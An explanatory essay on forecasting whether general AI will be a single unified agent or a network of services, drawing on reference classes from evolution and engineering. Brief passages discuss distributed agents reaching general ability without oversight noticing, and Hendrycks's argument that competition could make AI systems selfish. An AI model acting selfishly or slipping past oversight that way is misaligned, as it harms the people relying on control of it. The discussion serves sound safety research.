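# Choosing and combining reference classes when forecasting the architecture of general AI

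## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Forecasters argue about when it will arrive and about its architecture, meaning what parts it will have and how they will work together. One camp expects a single system that makes long plans and carries them out. The other expects general ability to come from many limited systems that pass work to each other, with none of them running the whole.

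Whether general AI arrives as a single system or as a network of separate agents affects what safety researchers should prepare for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers designed most of today's safety methods for a single powerful system. The maker of a single system can test it before release, but a network of agents might reach general ability without anyone noticing at the time.

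No undisputed general AI exists yet, so forecasters reason from things that do exist. Psychologists and statisticians have terms for this kind of reasoning, and a much smaller forecast is enough to introduce them.

### How long a textbook takes

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision-making. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long the full draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that Fox had never before connected what he knew about other teams with his estimate for this one. About 40 per cent of those teams had never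 finished, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the book ended up taking eight years.

The guess of two years was an inside view, a forecast that starts from the details of the case itself, which here were the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's second answer supplied an outside view, which starts from what happened in similar past cases. Those cases, the earlier curriculum teams, are the reference class. The base rate is the share of them that had a given outcome, so the base rate of failure was 40 per cent.

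Philosophers call the step from the class to the single case direct inference. If a proportion *x* of the members of class *F* have the property *G*, and all we know about an individual is that it belongs to *F*, then the probability that it has *G* is *x*. Kahneman's team was a curriculum team, and 40 per cent of curriculum teams failed, so its chance of failing was 40 per cent. Kahneman calls this the baseline prediction and treats it as an anchor, to be adjusted up or down for anything else known about the case. Fox's low opinion of the team should have raised the estimated chance of failure slightly.

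The story is weaker evidence for the outside view than it seems, because Fox's numbers came from memory and Kahneman himself calls their close match with the real result a fluke. Kahneman also argues that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer only if the forecaster has chosen the class properly, and in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007) he conceded that choosing it involves "many difficulties". He thought his own case was an easy one, but his team also belonged to the classes of all textbook projects, projects for that ministry, and teams writing for a subject no school had taught before. Each class presumably has its own failure rate. This is an example of the reference class problem, in which a case belongs to many classes with different base rates and it is unclear which rate applies.

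Fox knew of earlier projects of the same kind, but nobody knows of an earlier general AI. Every available reference class therefore consists of something else, such as animals, machines, companies or AI systems with narrower abilities, and the forecaster has to argue that its members are similar enough to general AI.

### Unified agents and AI services

A unified agent is one general system that plans and acts over long periods towards broad goals. "Maximise shareholder value" is a broad goal because no particular result completes it.

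An AI service delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, according to the definition in *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The term comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report by the engineer Eric Drexler. His standard example is translation, where the system receives a text, produces a translation and is then finished. A very good translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would still be a service, because that knowledge doesn't give it a goal beyond translating the text.

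In a distributed services model, general ability arises from many AI services working together, with no single agent in charge. Drexler calls this picture of general AI Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It allows agents as one class of product among others, and it includes services that coordinate other services and services that develop new ones.

The two pictures are less distinct than their definitions suggest. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) points out that the model depends on each service performing a specific, known task. Without that condition, the lobes of a human brain would count as services. Ngo also doubts that a coordinating service can stay bounded. If it has to allocate hundreds of other services and follow a complicated plan through to the end, it may have to run for as long as the plan does, and it would then look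 a lot like an agent. Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times before replying to it, guesses that Drexler would split the coordinator into smaller bounded services too, in which case they would still disagree about how well the divided coordinator could compete.

### Four questions inside "architecture"

Part of the trouble is that "unified" and "distributed" each cover several properties, and these can vary independently:

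1. Do developers train one general model, or many narrow ones?
2. Does one unit run, or do many run side by side?
3. Are the goals open-ended or bounded?
4. Does one party hold control, or do several?

The unified agent of the classic arguments has one model, runs as one unit, pursues open-ended goals and is controlled from a single centre. A market of specialised services from competing firms is the opposite in all four respects. Systems built so far tend to combine features of both.

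Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but nobody had written the whole proof in a form that a computer could check line by line. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude had done so in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. "Claude" here means dozens of agents, all running the same internal model, with some direction from a researcher.

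*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a larger team repeated the feat in November in 28.7 hours. The team's 1,000 agents all ran the same model, each in its own sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. The prompt made one agent the lead and the rest helpers. The lead's job was to divide the work, and the agents claimed tasks and left notes for each other in a shared database. They had a fixed list of 60 statements to prove, the last being the theorem itself, and 47 lemmas from the September proof to build on.

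On the four questions, this team was unified in its model and its control but distributed in its running units. Developers had trained one general model, a thousand units were running, and one company controlled the whole arrangement, including an automatic check on every command before it ran. The goal was bounded, since the work ended with the list, and Drexler expects a service to have this kind of goal. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to call the team one agent or many. The run shows that such a mixture is possible. It is weaker evidence of how common the mixture will be, because a long proof splits into parts unusually well, which Martin and colleagues give as a reason for choosing it.

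One answer can also change while the others stay the same. In January Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which hundreds of agents worked on a web browser. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, they worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Some agents planned, others carried out the tasks, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor found that a general model planned better than one trained specially for coding, and it now picks whichever model suits each role. That moves the system from one model towards many, but the number of running units, the bounded goal and the single owner need not change.

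Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents that are each less than general, and they cite Drexler as a forerunner. They also allow that the agents might be copies of a single base model, so a forecaster could accept their hypothesis and still answer "one model" to the question about training.

### A question that someone could score

A forecast can be checked only if people who watched the same events would agree on whether it came true. "General AI will be unified" fails that test, for the reasons just given. Existing forecast questions about general AI don't help much, because they mostly ask about dates. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, has drawn about 1,700 forecasters. Its rules require a "unified" system, integrated enough to explain its own reasoning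 on a test problem, and exclude a set of sub-systems put together for the separate tasks. A collection of narrow services that passed every test would not resolve the question, so the architecture is assumed and forecasters predict only the date.

A forecast of architecture has to do the reverse: fix the ability and leave the architecture open. For example:

> This question concerns the first AI system to complete at least 90 projects from a fixed list of 100, to a professional standard and with no human help after the opening instructions. The projects come from ten professions, and each takes a skilled person about a month. Will a single trained model have produced at least 90 per cent of that system's output? If no system completes 90 projects by 31 December 2035, the question is void.

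A panel appointed beforehand judges the work. Output is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. Versions adapted from the same base model count as one model. The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and a system with one model for its planners and another for its hundreds of workers could fall on either side of it. But the forecast can be scored, because anyone with the system's logs could work out which side it falls on.

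A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no.

This question covers only the number of models. Each of the other three properties needs a separate question about the same system and projects. Did more than one copy work at the same time? Did the system keep pursuing its own aims after the projects were done? Could one organisation, acting alone, have stopped every part of it? A forecaster might reasonably give quite different probabilities for the four questions.

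The level of ability being forecast matters as much as the wording about parts. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services will be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He disagrees with Drexler mainly about the first system far beyond human ability, which Ngo expects to be an agent with open-ended goals. If the forecast is about AI that can do a month of professional work, the two might give similar answers.

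### From tool AI to the choice of class

The dispute predates the term "service". In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied risks from advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but displays them and leaves the decision to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), which recounts Karnofsky's argument that AI would develop this way because most software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that most software doesn't. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Both men used existing software as their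 reference class but disagreed about its base rate. Drexler's 2019 report moved the argument from single tools to whole systems of services. Ngo's reply in January of that year defended the unified agent, arguing that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something competitive. The argument continues in *Position* (2026), a paper from May that favours systems of cooperating agents over a single scaled-up model but grants that nobody has proved them superior overall.

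Drexler and Ngo were looking at the same field in the same month, and much of their disagreement comes from what they compared it with. Ngo began with evolution, which has produced one known general intelligence, a species of individuals with open-ended goals. Drexler began with engineering, where people build complex functions by combining specialised parts. Read directly as base rates, evolution appears to favour a unified agent, and engineering distributed services. A general AI would belong to both classes, since it would be a general intelligence built by engineers.

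## The evolution of intelligence as the reference class

Ngo's case for the unified agent starts from humans, the only general intelligences anyone has observed. Each human is an agent with open-ended goals, so Ngo infers in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that general AI will probably be similar. Ngo offers this as a basic prior, a starting estimate to revise as evidence comes in, and thinks the comparison is stronger if progress in AI comes mostly from "semi-random search with lots of compute", as it did in evolution, and weaker if it comes from principled design.

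To extend conclusions about humans to AI, Ngo has to assume that agency and open-ended goals come with general intelligence and not with being an animal. People also sleep and grow old, and nobody expects general AI to do either. Open-ended goals are more likely than sleep to come with general intelligence, since a mind that deals with unfamiliar problems for years probably needs some aim that outlasts each of them. But natural selection favors reproduction, and there is no point at which a lineage has reproduced enough, so evolved creatures might have open-ended goals whether or not intelligence requires them.

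The condition about search partly answers this worry, because similar search processes may produce systems with similar traits. Ngo points out that people learned by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way, both as a species and as individuals. In 2019 many machine learning researchers expected to reach superhuman AI in a similar way, by training agents in simulated worlds through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that work. Ngo argues that such an agent would not be bounded in Drexler's sense, even if its owner used it as a service.

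Steven Byrnes, who also writes on AI safety, rejects the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Evolution produced the brain from scratch, without anyone understanding the result. Byrnes expects people to work out general AI's learning algorithm themselves, as they have with the well-known learning algorithms so far. Byrnes instead compares program code to the human genome, training to learning within one lifetime, and engineers to evolution. This weakens Ngo's prior less than it may first seem to, because the trained system still corresponds to an adult human, who is one agent. It also weakens the reason for expecting any particular goals, since on Byrnes's account engineers also write the reward.

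In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition would make AI systems selfish, much as natural selection has made animals selfish. They compare AI development to domestication, because developers choose with foresight which systems to keep and copy, as breeders select for traits like docility. But domestication changes an animal's temperament far more than its basic design, and a sheepdog is as much a single agent as a wolf. Ngo's prior is therefore better evidence that general AI will be a single agent than that it will have open-ended goals.

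### How many cases there are

Because humans are its only member, the class provides only weak evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives a rough measure of its strength. The rule starts by treating every base rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *s* unified cases out of *n*, the probability that the next case will be unified is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Observing one unified case out of one therefore raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

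A forecaster can include other animals to get more cases, but none of them has general intelligence, so the question becomes how evolution organises cognition of any kind.

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) sorts nervous systems into five types by how control flows through them. A hydra has a diffuse net of nerves and no brain, so each part of its body responds to what happens nearby. Flatworms and nematodes have a brain that sets priorities for the whole body. In insects, signals also loop back through the brain, which lets the brain hold information for a while. Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, have several systems of loops that run in parallel and affect each other. The human brain can also modify its own flow of control.

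Four of the five types have a central brain, and the exception, the hydra's type, supports only basic forms of learning. That looks like good evidence for unity, but Barron and colleagues argue that central control is what makes complex bodies with limbs possible. An animal has one body, which can't flee and feed at the same time, so something has to choose. An AI system that can run a thousand copies of itself has much less need to choose between actions. Central brains also divide work internally. In mammals, loops through the basal ganglia identify goals while loops through the cerebellum refine movements, and with practice some of the control shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum.

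The octopus is the obvious candidate for a distributed animal, but in terms of control it is closer to a unified agent than its neuron count suggests. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) puts 350 million of its 500 million neurons in the arms and at most 50 million in the central brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. The suckers on a severed arm still grasp what touches them for up to three hours, and a freshly severed arm pulls away from a pinprick. In the intact animal, however, the brain selects, starts and stops each action, and the arm's own nerves supply the details of the movement. When researchers stimulated the highest motor centres in the brain, several arms moved in the same way, and the researchers could not target a particular arm. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* (2025) also describes a "partially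 decentralized" nervous system that the brain coordinates overall. This division of labour somewhat resembles Cursor's browser project, where some agents planned and others worked out the details.

Insect colonies are a much clearer and more successful case of distributed cognition. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022) cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's view that social insects would dominate the biosphere if humans had failed to colonise the planet. Biologists often treat a colony as a single "superorganism", but Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, stress that its members move and decide for themselves, unlike the cells of a body. When an ant colony needs a new nest, each scout rates the sites it visits on features such as entrance size and light level. The colony moves when enough scouts favour one site, and larger groups choose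 more accurately. Colonies are also more consistent than single ants. An ant may switch its preference between two nests when researchers add a third that is worse than both, but the colony has often chosen before any one ant has seen enough nests to make that mistake.

It is unclear whether this advantage survives in groups of cleverer individuals. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle, which involved manoeuvring a large load through a complicated space. Ants did better in larger groups and people did worse, although people still beat ants on average. When the researchers restricted communication, human groups fell back on the most obvious moves so that everyone could agree. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that simple minds scale up easily while complex ones need a lot of communication.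 AI agents are complex, but they can also exchange messages much faster than people can, so larger groups of them could do better or worse than smaller ones.

An ant colony is also a poor model for Drexler's specialised services. According to *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* (2015), ants are largely interchangeable, and an ant's next task depends on its local interactions rather than a fixed speciality. A colony is more like the thousand copies of one model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, since those copies could also take up whichever task was open.

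If vertebrates, octopuses and individual insects count as unified and colonies count as distributed, three of the four cases are unified, and Laplace's rule gives 2/3 again. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence, and other ways of counting would give other answers. For example, counting each vertebrate species separately would add tens of thousands of unified cases. But those species inherited their brains from common ancestors, so they provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence than that.

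### Modules from a cost on connections

A single agent's brain can consist of fairly separate parts. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) investigated why evolved networks so often contain modules, clusters with many internal connections and few to other clusters. They simulated the evolution of small networks that received input from an eight-pixel "retina". For all 256 possible patterns, each network had to determine whether both the left and right halves contained an object.

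In each trial, a population of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. Fitter networks tended to leave more copies, with random mutations. The researchers ran 50 trials in which fitness depended only on correct answers. In 50 more, they also penalised each network for the total squared length of its connections, though this penalty affected selection only a quarter of the time.

They measured modularity with a score, Q, that compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. The median Q was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. Separate modules for the left and right halves appeared in 56 per cent of the penalised trials and in none of the others. The penalised networks were also slightly more accurate, with a median of 100 per cent correct against 98. The researchers then changed the task so that an object on either side was enough.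 Networks that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65. The penalty produced more modular networks even on a task that did not divide into parts.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that a penalty on connections also arranges modules into a hierarchy. Without the penalty, no hierarchy evolved even when the task was hierarchical.

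Ngo replies to this kind of evidence that general AI may well be modular, as long as the modules emerge from training. This reply works as a defence of the single agent. Drexler's services need known tasks, and nobody assigned tasks to the modules in these networks. The modules also shared one output and one fitness score, so nothing in the experiment resembles separate agents with separate goals.

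The experiment is a bigger problem for Ngo's condition about search. Both sets of trials used the same search on the same task, but they produced different architectures because only one penalized connections. If that holds more widely, knowing that a search produced both people and AI is not enough to predict AI's form. A forecaster would also need to know what each search penalized. Connections in brains use energy and material and add delay, and the constraints on training and running an AI system may be quite different. The networks had at most 23 nodes, though, so the result is stronger evidence that penalties can shape architecture than of how they would affect a very large system.

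### The person or the society

The standard for general AI is the ability to do everything people routinely do, which no single person can. Few auditors, for example, could remove an appendix. By this standard, the only known general intelligence is a society with a division of labour, which is a distributed system. Boudry and Friederich suggest something similar when they attribute human dominance over other species to intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence".

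The forecast reverses depending on whether the single case in the reference class is a person or a society. Counting the person gives one unified agent out of one, so Laplace's rule puts the probability that general AI will be a unified agent at 2/3. Counting the society instead gives none out of one, and the probability falls to 1/3.

Groups can outperform the same number of individuals working separately, even without dividing the labour. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* (2022) compared real groups of these small monkeys with "virtual" groups, made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups solved more problems and solved them faster. Marmosets were less afraid of unfamiliar objects when in company, but this did not fully explain the difference. They also kept trying for longer in groups, especially after one of them had found the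 answer. The result is only weak evidence about distributed services, because the monkeys encouraged each other and did not split the problem up.

A defender of Ngo can answer that a person can learn almost any job in a society, even if nobody has time to learn them all. The individual is then general, and still counts as the one unified case, if "general" refers to what a system can learn, though the society fits the word better if it refers to what a system can already do. Either way, human societies don't look much like collections of narrow services, because their members share one general design and become specialists through training. On the four questions from the previous section, a society has one model in many running units, with open-ended goals and several parties in control. Its running units and control are distributed, but it hardly matches the feature Drexler emphasises most,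 which is that each component has a bounded task.

Biology may not be able to settle which unit to count. *Collective intelligence* (2024) treats cognitive abilities as a spectrum and applies the idea of intelligence to collectives at many scales, including systems without a central nervous system. On that approach, a person is already a collective, and asking whether human intelligence is unified makes sense only after choosing a scale.

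### What every observer will find

Whichever unit one counts, people were bound to find that intelligence had evolved on Earth, because otherwise they would not be here to notice. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) call this an observation selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and use it to examine the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence.

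They compare two possibilities, one in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life and one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so it can't use that fact to work out which possibility is true. Echolocation is different, because people could have existed on a planet without it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth should make them think the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

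How much this matters for intelligence depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some chosen kind. On this assumption, the fact that intelligence evolved is almost no evidence about how easily it evolves. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example above, SIA favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

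Reasoning about how easily intelligence evolves can also be applied to the form it takes. Suppose that unified and distributed general intelligences are each either common or very rare, in a universe large enough for both to occur somewhere. The four combinations are initially equally likely, so the probability that any given evolved intelligence is unified is 1/2. People then observe that their own intelligence is unified, if each individual is counted as one intelligence. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to civilisations instead of single observers, and doing the same here simplifies the calculation.

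| Which kinds are common | Chance that another is unified | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unified | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only distributed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Under SSA, each combination gains or loses probability according to the share of its civilisations that are unified. Under SIA, the change depends on the number of unified civilisations, so both combinations in which unified civilisations are rare drop out. The average of the second column is 3/4 under either set of probabilities. The starting numbers are invented, but the example shows that SSA and SIA can agree about the form of intelligence while disagreeing enormously about how easily it evolves. They can agree because being an observer doesn't guarantee being a unified one, just as it doesn't guarantee living on a planet with echolocation.

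The exception is the case where distributed intelligences contain no observers, perhaps because they are like ant colonies in which no ant wonders about its origins. Everyone who asked the question would then belong to a unified intelligence, so SSA would leave the probability at its starting value of 1/2, although SIA would still give 3/4. Human societies are full of observers, so the exception matters only for distributed intelligences very unlike them.

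Observer selection can also hide luck in how the human form came about. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so, as humans have by becoming the dominant tool-users and driving other species to extinction. The reference class might then have only one member even if many forms could have worked. They also describe a kind of dead end, in which the first nervous system to evolve fills the available niches and keeps out designs with more potential. Observers would exist only where the early design happened to scale up, and they could easily mistake it for the only possible design.

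Evidence from outside the human line of descent avoids much of this problem, since people would exist whether or not octopuses had evolved intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Both lines went on to evolve memory and tool use, and Barron and colleagues place both in the same architectural type. This is probably the best evidence in the class that intelligence tends towards one form. Shulman and Bostrom add two cautions. Animals that behave similarly may have brains that differ in ways nobody has observed, and some of those designs might never scale up to human level. The separate lines also share whatever their ancestor already had. Simple worms have central brains today, so octopuses and vertebrates may have inherited central control rather than evolving it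 independently.

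## Engineered technology as the reference class

Forecasters can draw on thousands of cases from engineering, often with records of who designed each machine and why, but only a handful of separate cases from evolution. Drexler groups general AI with engineered technologies because AI systems also come out of research and development.

Drexler assumes that AI will gradually become able to automate any task people do. The parts of AI research that people still do are such tasks, so he concludes that AI will gradually automate AI research, and that progress will speed up as it does.

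Writers since the 1960s have called the extreme version of this feedback an intelligence explosion, and they have usually pictured a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. Drexler looks instead at the work of AI researchers, who develop training algorithms, write benchmarks, search for better network designs and design chips. These tasks are loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything, so a collection of services could do them. The technology as a whole would improve without any one system improving itself, and agents would be "products—not components" of the process.

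Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. A released AI system can be fixed software that learns nothing while in use. Developers can collect data from every copy (a fleet of self-driving cars might supply millions of miles a day), train a better version centrally, and test it before release. Drexler expects this to work better than a system that modifies itself, because it pools data from all the copies and leaves time for testing.

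This is a good argument that fast progress doesn't need a self-improving agent, but a weaker one about architecture. Separate tasks don't require separate systems. One trained model could both write benchmarks and design chips, and all three steps would still hold. People might also build agents for reasons unrelated to speeding up research.

Drexler presents the services model as a description of how developers work, but he also recommends that they stick to it because he thinks it is safer. A forecaster has to set the recommendation aside, since a safer design isn't necessarily a more common one. The description itself is fairly moderate, since Drexler expects complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", with broad services calling on narrower ones, as in ordinary software.

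### Software that could act

The 2012 dispute over tool AI used a narrower class, existing software. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, and differ only in whether they display the result or act on it. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the last step, so they can build either version. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

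Karnofsky concluded that a tool should be the default picture of general AI, because practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. The share of software that can run as a tool and the share that does are different base rates. The trading programs in Yudkowsky's reply could list their trades for a person to approve, so they count towards the first. But their owners let them trade directly, because prices move faster than people can read, so they count against the second. Forecasting what people will build requires the second rate, and Karnofsky gave only his impression of it.

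He also discussed the objection that developers would choose agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that developers this reckless would probably ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories too. That is a reasonable criticism of the institute's plans, but it leaves open whether such developers would build the first general AI.

Karnofsky's claim is about whether a system acts, not how many parts it has. A single enormous model that only gave advice would be a tool.

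### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a parable to explain why complex things come in parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and phone calls from customers keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the piece he is working on.

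Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent at each part. Tempus then finishes a whole watch uninterrupted about 43 times in a million (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes a ten-part subassembly uninterrupted about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰).

Simon estimated from this that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The estimate is about twice too high, because he used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per finished assembly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an engineering course at MIT, gives the right method. Let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each part and *S*(*k*) the average number of steps needed to put *k* parts together. Adding the last part takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to assemble the other *k* − 1 parts. So

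*S*(*k*) = *T* + *T* × *S*(*k* − 1),

and since *S*(0) = 0, this adds up to

*S*(*k*) = (*T*ᵏ − 1)/*p*.

Tempus needs *S*(1,000) steps. Hora needs *S*(10), about 10.6 steps, for each of 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). The same formula gives the results for other rates of interruption.

| Chance of interruption at each part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's steps divided by Hora's |
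|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |

At one step a minute with no breaks, and a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each step, Hora would finish a watch in under 20 hours and Tempus in a little over four years. But Hora's advantage depends almost entirely on how often the phone rings. If nobody calls, Hora is slower, because joining the subassemblies takes 110 extra steps. The two methods break even at roughly one interruption for every 5,000 parts.

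For an AI system, the closest equivalent of a phone call is probably an error that spoils unfinished work. Simon himself extended the parable to problem-solving. In the search for a proof, a partial result that clearly makes progress plays the role of a stable subassembly. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could work like Hora because later errors could not undo a lemma that a computer had already checked.

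However, the partial result has to be recognisable. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can test only complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Dividing up a project helps much less if nobody can tell whether a piece is right until the whole is finished.

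The parable doesn't clearly favour Drexler over Ngo. Simon also applied it to living things, in which cells form tissues, tissues form organs, and the resulting animal is still one agent. He used "hierarchy" to mean only systems inside systems, with or without a boss. He thought many of these were "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions. The temperature evens out within each room after a few hours and throughout the building after a few days. Both a network of AI services and the modules of a single brain could fit this description.

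Saltzer adds that Simon's thesis is about which complex systems survive, which is different from advising engineers to start with a hierarchy. The operating system MS-DOS had almost no hierarchy at first. Early file systems and the names of computers on networks were also flat until later designers added levels. If new technologies often begin with little hierarchy, a base rate taken from mature ones will overstate how modular the first general AI will be.

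### IBM's System/360

The best-known case for building in modules comes from the computer industry, which Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School studied in their book *Design Rules*. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) quotes their account of the problem manufacturers faced around 1960. A computer's parts depended on each other so heavily that engineers had to design every new system from scratch. Only new systems could use new technology, and supporting customers' older programs was becoming a "problem of nightmarish proportions".

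IBM responded with System/360, the first modular family of computers. According to Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360*, the company spent five billion dollars on it and made all its existing computers obsolete when it announced the family on 7 April 1964. The processors ranged from small to large but ran the same programs, so a growing business could move to a bigger machine without rewriting its software. Other companies soon sold devices that plugged into the connection points IBM had designed for its own equipment. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and Baldwin and Clark found that 80 per cent of them made modules rather than whole systems.

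Baldwin and Clark explain the value of modules in terms of options. Designers can try several versions of one module and keep the best without changing the rest. Suppose a computer has ten modules, and each attempt at a module has an even chance of success. With two attempts at every module, the chance of getting a good version of every module is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent. With two attempts at the whole computer and no mixing of parts between them, the chance is 0.2 per cent.

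System/360 is strong evidence that modular designs can transform an industry, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because Baldwin and Clark chose it for its importance. It also shows that modularity can begin with central control. IBM designed the connection points, at enormous expense, and the market of independent suppliers developed afterwards.

### Where engineers integrate

Not every technology followed computers into modular design. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA urged his group to design missile seekers and cameras the way others designed chips. Chip design was attractive because about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts to full production in three years, whereas an airliner with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years.

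Whitney argued that the method would not transfer, because chips process signals and most large machines process power. A chip that runs on 5 volts treats anything below 0.5 volts as zero, so small disturbances disappear. In a jet engine, the side effects can be as powerful as the engine's main function, and a rotor more than about 0.01 per cent out of balance will explode.

The elements of a chip also draw almost no power from each other, so each behaves the same in a system as it does alone. Engineers can test a library of elements once and combine them freely. A turbine and the propeller it drives affect each other's behavior, so engineers have to design them together. To isolate the two as well as chip elements are isolated, engineers would need a turbine the size of a house driving a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

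Weight also limits how modular a machine can be. The outer case of a car's automatic transmission carries the drive load, holds the fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position. If each job had a separate part, the transmission would be too big and heavy. Whitney predicted that machines of this kind would not become more modular.

In *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) expected limits on weight, space and power to produce more integrated designs. To test this, they took apart a mobile phone and a desk phone, and a laptop and a desktop computer. The mobile phone performed 4.6 functions per component against the desk phone's 4.1, and the laptop 6.0 against the desktop's 4.4. The portable products also scored as less modular on two measures of how their components connect, although the phones differed by only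 0.02 on one of them. Four products are too few for a base rate, but Whitney's point about weight evidently extends to some electronics.

Clayton Christensen, known for his theory of disruptive innovation, argued that integrated designs tend to win while a product performs less well than its users need, because engineers can adjust every part to suit the others without being constrained by standard connections. Once the product is more than good enough, he argued, users stop paying for extra performance and start to care about price, convenience and choice, and modular designs take over.

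This rule helps forecasters because it gives a reason why a technology's architecture might change over time. But it is easy to misuse, because after an integrated design wins, anyone can say that performance must have been inadequate. To make a real prediction with it, a forecaster has to measure what users need before seeing which design succeeds. The laptop and the mobile phone fit the rule loosely at best, since Hölttä and colleagues looked at physical limits and did not measure what users needed.

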